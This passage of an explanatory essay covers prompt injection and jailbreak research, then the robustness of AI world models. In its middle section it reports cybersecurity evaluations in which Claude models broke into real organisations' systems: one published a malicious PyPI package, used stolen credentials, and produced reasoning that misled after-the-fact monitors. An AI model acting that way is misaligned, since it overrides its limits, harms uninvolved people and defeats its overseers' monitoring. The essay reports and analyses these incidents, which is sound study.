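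In the same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly said that prompt injection attacks may never be fully mitigated, according to Tech Digest. Villpress' *OpenAI Says AI Browsers Might Always Face Prompt Injection Risks* summarises the centre's advice as reducing the risk instead of trying to remove it.

OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering. The comparison is partly reassuring, because people bank and shop online even though scams persist. But copies of one assistant share the same weaknesses, as Waymo's cars do, so an injection that works on one copy will probably work on many others until the company changes the model.

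OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a training cycle meant to fix weaknesses before criminals use them. OpenAI trains an automated attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for success, and then trains the agent against the attacks that the attacker discovers. This cycle can make attacks harder, but it does not show that none remain. After nine rounds of a similar cycle, the Go program KataGo was still vulnerable to a new attacker.

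Limits on what an agent can do depend less on its judgement. An assistant that can read mail but not send it cannot forward a confidential message, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. Such limits also make agents less useful, since people want agents that can act.

### Are these problems harder than altered images?

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on language models pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those posed by altered images. They point out that even the simplest version of the image problem, where an attacker can change the image only up to a fixed limit, remains largely unsolved after a decade.

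Jailbreaks are harder to judge than attacks on classifiers, which succeed if the label is wrong. A jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful, and people disagree about what is harmful or whether a set of instructions would really work. Prompt injection is easier to judge, because the attacker often has a definite goal, such as getting an email sent, and anyone can check whether it happened. Neither kind of attack has a natural limit on how much the attacker can change the input. The question doesn't affect whether an answer is harmful, so a researcher has no reason to require that the question stay close to some original.

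Defending a language model is harder when there is no stated limit on how much an attacker can change the text. Adversarial training and the certificates of Cohen and colleagues both depend on such a limit. Without one, a developer can only train against known attacks, filter the text or add random changes, and cannot state precisely what the result guarantees. Strong attacks are also harder to find, because words cannot change by a tiny amount the way pixel values can.

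Researchers struggle to measure how well a defence works. They often ask another language model to decide whether an answer was harmful, but that model makes mistakes and is open to attack. They also have to measure usefulness across a very wide range of tasks, because a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. Companies change their models without notice, so researchers can't be sure that two tests used the same system.

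Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers seeking scientific progress study smaller problems with exact definitions. Critics could object that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues accept that attacks on language models can do real harm and that showing this is worthwhile, but they argue that researchers who cannot solve the smaller problems have little hope of solving the vague ones.

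Another objection is that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a language model only has to avoid explaining how to build a bomb, while a classifier has to recognise guacamole when it is there and not mistake a cat for it. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms, and that a person can split a dangerous question into several harmless ones.

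Companies could also surround a model with filters and other safeguards until the chance of failure is small enough. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but they worry that such systems become too complex and closed for outsiders to test properly.

The most important disagreement is over whether models are already getting harder to attack. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that attacks on reasoning models tended to succeed less often when the models spent more computation reasoning before they answered. Rando and colleagues cite this work and grant that newer models may generally resist attacks better, but they say that the progress has been in average cases and that worst-case security has barely improved. The results for the 12 retested defences support them, because a low success rate for ordinary attacks gave almost no indication of how often determined attacks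 would succeed.

Extra reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a suspicious instruction, but it also produces more text that can go wrong and influence everything after it. The sentence about cats misled models built to reason at length. A much more serious case in 2026 raised the same concern.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

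In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described its environment as simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too much on the models' own statements. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a willingness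 to risk harm to finish a task.

The incidents could also count as a failure of robustness. Breaking into every system within reach is often the right behaviour in a closed exercise, and the models kept doing it after the conditions had changed. Anthropic had never tested them on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The prompt also contained a false premise, and false premises alone were enough to mislead models in Lyu and colleagues' science tasks.

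If that were the whole explanation, better evidence should have changed what the models did. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence. The results differed from model to model:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This fits a failure of robustness fairly well, although attacking a company without checking was also reckless.
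- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. In the incident it stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. In most of the reruns it kept attacking, so the good ending may have been luck.
- **Claude Mythos 5** became more likely to mention possible harm when the evidence of reality was clearer, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

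When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident, without the earlier text, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The long context had therefore made the model's judgement worse, which resembles a failure of robustness. But better recognition would not fix a model that acknowledges a greater risk to real people and carries on. Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour as misaligned, which seems right even if an unfamiliar situation brought it out.

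Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so this kind of behaviour did not require an accidental connection.

In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may not predict what they would do on a real system.

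The reasoning that Mythos 5 produced could also mislead other models. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its account of a simulation would have convinced them that nobody was being harmed. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

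## 2022 to 2026: tests of the claim that networks lack a model of the world

The Claude models that broke into real companies had treated a live network as a simulation, so they acted on a wrong picture of their surroundings. Some critics think deep learning systems are brittle because they largely lack a world model, an internal representation of the things in an environment and how they change.

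At the start of 2022, the evidence that networks lack a model of the world consisted mostly of examples of their failures. Many people assumed that a network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence would learn little more than surface patterns. Later that year, researchers found a usable representation of a game board inside a network that had only ever received lists of moves. The dispute since then has been about when networks form world models and whether having one makes them robust.

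### The argument and three meanings of "world model"

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training finds whatever patterns predict the right answers in the training data.
2. Some of those patterns hold only under the conditions in which people collected the data.
3. To stay correct when conditions change, a system has to represent what is present and how things affect one another.
4. Training a network to predict does not reliably produce such a representation.
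5. More data and larger networks will therefore not cure brittleness, and engineers must add the missing model or change how systems learn.

The evidence on shortcuts, such as the pneumonia detector that relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, supports the argument's assumption about patterns. The assumptions about what robustness requires and what training can produce are harder to establish.

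Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning cannot by itself tell causes from correlations and works best in a world that stays the same. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposed combining networks with symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules, and building systems around models of particular things, their properties and their relations. In a 2025 essay, Marcus applied the argument to chatbots. They could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves, which he took as a sign that they lack a world model, a lasting record that the system keeps up to date. In chess, that record would include the position of every piece.

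Yoshua Bengio used "model of the world" to mean something closer to a sense of which features matter. A person still recognises a lion in a doctored photograph that a network labels a library, because they rely on the ears, tail and mane and ignore incidental details. In *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool*, Bengio added that agents have to learn about causes by acting and experimenting. On this view, writing rules into a network would not be enough.

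In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described a world model as a learned simulator inside an agent. The agent proposes actions, the simulator predicts the resulting state, and the agent picks the actions whose predicted outcome best meets its objectives. LeCun wanted the simulator to predict an abstract summary of the next state instead of every pixel, since most pixel details are unpredictable and irrelevant. More recently, he defined a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). In the same article, Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, calls the term one of the "most overloaded" in AI.

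A system can have a world model in one of these senses but not another. For instance, a chess program keeps a perfect record of where the pieces are but may misjudge which threats matter.

### What good decisions reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that robustness requires a causal model of the world, at least for certain tasks. A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes.

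A causal model contains more than correlations. Suppose that infections cause fevers, and a hospital gives every patient a drug that lowers their temperature. An agent that has learned only that infected patients tend to have fevers would send infected people home, while one that has learned that infections cause fevers could work out that a normal temperature is no longer a sign of health.

In the theorem, an agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a score. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible average. Conditions then shift in ways that each change a variable independently of the other variables, for example by fixing it at one value or adding noise. Shifts can also be mixed at random, and the agent is told which shift has happened. If its regret stays below δ under all such shifts, an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's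 decisions alone. The model's probabilities are exact when δ is zero, and for small δ the bound on their error grows in proportion to δ.

A small example shows how decisions can give away probabilities. In a factory, 20% of parts are faulty, and an agent scores one point for correctly guessing whether a random part is faulty or sound. Now someone replaces a share q of the parts with faulty ones. The total share of faulty parts becomes

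q + (1 − q) × 0.2.

This passes one half at q = 0.375, where the best guess switches from "sound" to "faulty". An observer who doesn't know the 20% figure can raise q gradually, note where the agent switches, and calculate

(0.5 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

An agent whose regret can be as high as 0.02 might switch anywhere between about 0.36 and 0.39, and the observer's estimate would fall between 0.18 and 0.22. The full proof uses many such switching points to recover the arrows as well, including those between variables the agent never observes.

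The theorem shows that a robust agent's decisions carry the same information as a causal model, but not that its network contains a part that an engineer could find and read. It also does not show that a brittle system lacks such a model, because a system could hold the right information and fail to use it. Richens and Everitt require good decisions under shifts to every variable in the environment, and they expect an agent that handles fewer shifts to reveal only some of the causal relations. Their proof does not cover tasks in which the decision changes the environment, such as driving or playing Go, though they expect that it could be extended.

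The theorem also does not cover how to train such an agent. If the data cannot show whether A causes B or B causes A, no amount of training on those data will determine which is true.

### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Because a move can change the colour of discs that have been there since the start, someone who hears only the list of moves must keep track of the board to know which moves are legal.

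In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. The model has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 symbols, one for each playable square, according to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Its training games used randomly chosen legal moves, so it learned to predict which moves were legal, not which were good.

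To check whether the network's internal signals encode the board, the researchers used a probe, a small second model that predicts what is on each square from those signals. The probe succeeded, which shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The researchers then edited the signals to encode a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. Richens and Everitt note that this worked even for boards outside the range of the training data.

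The Othello network learned to keep a record of the board and update it as the game goes on, which roughly fits Marcus's definition, and it was trained only to predict the next move. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The paper reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the seven models had learned very similar features. Training on prediction can therefore produce a world model, though these results don't show whether it usually does.

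### Taxi routes and detours

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly without any representation of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A column is a legal choice until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move on more than 99% of possible boards because so few boards have a full column.

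A stricter test compares the continuations a network allows after two different sequences of moves. If both sequences lead to the same position, the same continuations are possible after each, so a network with a coherent world model should allow the same ones. If the positions differ, it should allow some continuation after one sequence that it rules out after the other.

One test used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. The networks received a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east", and had to predict the next direction. One network trained on the shortest routes between real taxi pickup and drop-off points, another on routes that would be shortest if travel times varied, and a third on random walks through the streets. For trips not in its training data, the first network produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

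The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal direction picked at random, making sure the destination could still be reached.

| Training routes | Probe finds the current intersection | Same-position test (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per step | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
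| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with varied travel times | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The training routes in the first row average about 38 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of trips would include at least one. Since 31% of trips failed, a single detour was probably enough to ruin most of the trips that had one, because the network could find its way only along the kind of route it had learned.

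The probe results would have suggested otherwise, because the probe could read the taxi's current position from all three networks more than 90% of the time. But a network can encode the taxi's position without encoding which streets lead out of it.

The network trained on random routes is the hardest to fit into the argument, because it was fairly robust despite having a rather bad map. It confused positions in half of the same-position tests. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its routes, some streets pointed in impossible directions and others would have had to pass over neighbouring streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a far better map, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes. Yet it still reached the destination 97% of the time when half of its choices were replaced. It was less robust to hostile detours.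 With a 75% chance of a detour at each step, it completed 74% of trips when the detours were random, but only 51% when each detour was the legal direction to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

The same tests explain some of the disagreement about Othello. The network trained on random games passed them, and its predictions were nearly perfect even when researchers forced unusual moves on it. A similar network trained on championship games failed the tests and predicted poorly after forced moves, although the two had scored about equally on older measures. Strong players rarely make strange moves, just as shortest routes rarely contain wrong turns. In both cases, training on varied data that included many bad choices produced a better model and more robust behaviour. Researchers similarly found that CLIP's robustness came from the variety of its images.

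### A puzzle solver that fails on a solved puzzle

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built an example small enough to follow completely. The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as 16 symbols for the starting board, followed by the number of the tile to slide at each move and a full stop once the board was in order. A teacher program solved a million random boards, and a small GPT model learned to continue the resulting sequences.

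The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards (99.9%). On 2,996 it made exactly the moves the teacher would have made, and on two it found a different solution. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from solved. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that could not move, and lost. It did the same when given a board that was already solved, instead of stopping. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

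Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training boards would probably include none that easy. Bhatia points out that people fail in the opposite way, since a person who can solve hard puzzles can solve easy ones too.

Lack of exposure is only part of the explanation. Every solution in the training data ends with the solved board, where the correct next symbol is the full stop. The model was trained on a million such examples and almost always got the symbol right at the end of a game, but it failed when the identical board came at the beginning. This is a small instance of the same-position test, since two sequences lead to the same board. The network continued them differently, so it had not learned a rule about boards that applied regardless of how the board was reached.

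Adding a few thousand easy boards to the training set would probably fix this fault. Bhatia found it easily because people know what an easy puzzle looks like, but for most tasks nobody has a list of the situations that the training data left out.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the law of gravity, which explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could also get from predicting orbits to the law that explains them. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is exact.

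By Newton's law, the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to output this force, supplying 1% of the true values for our own solar system. If it had organised what it learned around gravity, a few examples should have been enough. Its forces were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems, applied it to five different samples, and searched for the formula that best described its answers in each. They got five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

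The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the comparison model had the planet's mass, m₂, as an input and the network did not. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier sun, so a list of positions contains almost no information about m₂, and no one could calculate the force from the positions alone. The missing mass may account for some of the strange formulas, but it doesn't explain the poor results in our own solar system, where the network had examples of the true forces. Along a single orbit, the force changes with distance, and the network could have worked out the distance.

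Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello with a test of this kind. They trained networks briefly on invented yes-or-no questions about the board and checked whether the networks' new answers depended on the board alone. Often they didn't. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they had to reconstruct the board, they got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board were often the same as on the real one. They had learned about as much of the board as their original training task required. Networks that did better on this test also learned other board-related tasks better, so the missing detail hindered later learning.

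Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing the failure to ordinary design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two distant ones. After training, its internal map of space was still too imprecise for calculating a distance, let alone a force. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as plain numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up.

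With these changes the network learned Kepler's ellipses. To get Newton's law, Liu and colleagues also had to limit how far back it could look. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Two past positions are therefore enough if the network can compute the acceleration, which depends on gravity. A network restricted to two positions encoded the force almost exactly, with an R² of about 0.999. A network that could use 100 positions instead encoded the shape of the ellipse (R² of 0.998), and encoded the force less precisely (about 0.9).

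So the same kind of network can learn either model, depending on its designers' choices. But the designers chose the restriction because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They also used a simpler task, in which the sun's pull was the same in every example and the planet's mass did not matter.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the network with Kepler's ellipses made better forecasts than the Newtonian one. It fitted a curve to 100 positions, which averages out noise, while the Newtonian network calculated forces from two positions, which magnifies it. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in situations far outside its training data, where a world model should help. They describe this as speculation and did not test it.

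### Simulators with errors to exploit

Even if training on prediction yields patchy world models, engineers can deliberately build a system around one. Ha and Schmidhuber did this in *World Models* (2018). One network compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, another learned to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action, and a very small third network chose the actions. For a game in which the player had to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, the agent practised entirely inside the learned simulator before playing the real game.

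The agent learned to exploit the simulator's errors. It found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With the simulator at its most predictable, the agent survived about 2,086 time steps in simulation but 193 in the real game, which was no better than moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the simulator's predictions more random to make its errors harder to exploit. The agent trained this way survived 918 steps in simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

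An agent trained in a simulator learns to do whatever raises its score, and exploiting the simulator's mistakes is often the easiest way. The learned world model was itself a brittle network, and the agent exploited its errors much as an attacker follows the gradient to fool an image classifier.

Simulators have improved a lot since then, and some can now turn a single camera image and a list of robot movements into a realistic video of what should happen next. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared such videos with real recordings. They recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers in sessions of about two minutes, then gave seven simulators the first image and the exact movements. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated recordings had failed. These failures matter because a simulator that showed every grasp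 succeeding would look convincing but be useless for planning. In one example, the real gripper missed the fruit, but the simulated one picked it up.

One measure, from 0 to 100, is how closely things in the video follow their real positions. Over the first 30 seconds with one type of robot, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the robot's arm and 45.4 for the object it was handling. Another simulator, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. All seven simulators scored lower on objects than on arms or hands, with every type of robot.

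The arm is easier to predict because the simulator receives its movements as input. To predict how the fruit moves, the simulator has to rely on what it has learned about contact, weight and friction. The fruit's lower score is therefore the better measure of a world model in LeCun's sense. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, though, since a small piece of fruit may be harder to match between two videos than a large arm. The researchers also tested the Nano version of Cosmos 3, the smaller of its two main sizes.

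Errors grew as the videos got longer. The table gives results for the same robot.

| Simulator | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full session | Correct physical outcomes, full session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 60.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 33.4 |

The best simulator got only about 60% of the physical outcomes right. Roughly 60% of the real attempts succeeded, so if each attempt had a single outcome to check, a simulator that always showed success would do about as well. GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage because its developers had pretrained it on an earlier version of the same robot. On a less familiar robot, its overall score for the full session fell to 51.2.

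None of this shows whether robots with world models are more robust than robots without them. The main alternative to a world model is a network that maps camera images and instructions directly to movements. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, concluded that nobody can yet tell. Only 11 benchmarks explicitly compared the two approaches, and only four followed a prediction through to an action that the robot carried out.

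### Exact rules and a lost game of Go

Brittleness in Go programs is hard to blame on a missing world model. A Go program's search applies the exact rules, so it calculates without error what the board will look like after any sequence of moves. The program therefore has the perfect record of the stones that Marcus asks for, and a perfect simulator of each move, which is a large part of what LeCun asks for. Yet KataGo, which plays far above human level, lost to an amateur who surrounded a loop of its stones.

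A defender of the argument can reply that the program's world includes its opponent as well as the rules of Go. KataGo's search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's own network, so it treats the opponent as a player like KataGo and predicts poorly when the opponent is setting a trap. The rules also don't state whether a group of stones will survive. The search can't continue to the end of the game, so it relies on the network's estimate. That estimate was badly wrong in the loop positions, so the program misjudged what mattered, in Bengio's terms, even though it had every detail of the board.

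That is a good account of the failure, but it is also a substantial concession, because it means that neither an exact record nor an exact simulator is enough. An agent of LeCun's design would need to judge the states it predicts, and if a trained network does the judging, those judgments will have the network's weaknesses. Richens and Everitt proved that a correct causal model contains enough information to determine the best decisions, but not that an agent can work them out in the time available. For example, the rules of Go determine perfect play, but no computer can calculate it on a full-size board.

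### Theorems without a hand-built model

The other objection comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes prize problem on fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Credit for the idea is disputed. The next month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus. Nobody had built a model of fluids or waves into these systems. If systems without one could learn only surface patterns, they should not have been able to solve problems that had defeated specialists for decades.

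Critics have three main replies. One is that these systems are hybrids. Marcus has long counted Go programs as hybrids because they join a network to a tree search, and a program that checks proofs with formal logic is among the most symbolic kinds of software. This argument fits the local smoothing proof less well than it fits a system that uses the checker while working, because the checker confirmed that proof but apparently did not find it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its translation into the checking language Lean to the following day.

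A stronger reply is that finding a proof and being robust are nearly opposite tests. A search for a proof needs one success, and it can throw away every failed attempt. Suppose that each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

A system that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has about a 99.995% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 independent attempts. An attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts against a system that answers correctly 99.9% of the time has the same chance of finding a failure. A system can therefore make a historic discovery with a low success rate and still be insecure with a very high one. This reply defends the claim that networks are brittle, but it does little for the claim that they lack world models, because new proofs at this level are hard to explain without some accurate,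 if patchy, internal grasp of the mathematics.

LeCun and others who work on robots can reply that mathematics is a special case. Its objects have exact definitions, text describes them completely, and a checker can settle whether a step is valid. None of this is true of a cup on a table. Martin Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug because doing so depends on geometry, the motion of the hand and its contact with the mug. The WorldOracle scores for objects fit this reply well, but the reply covers only physical tasks. It can't explain why a language model obeys a hostile email, which consists entirely of text.

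The replies also make the argument harder to test. If its defenders treat every failure as evidence that a world model is missing, and every success as evidence that the system learned or borrowed one, no result can count against the argument. The taxi study avoided this problem by specifying in advance that the world model was a street map and that detours should expose a bad one. The result was still mixed. The network with the best map was also the most robust, but its map still contained many impossible streets.
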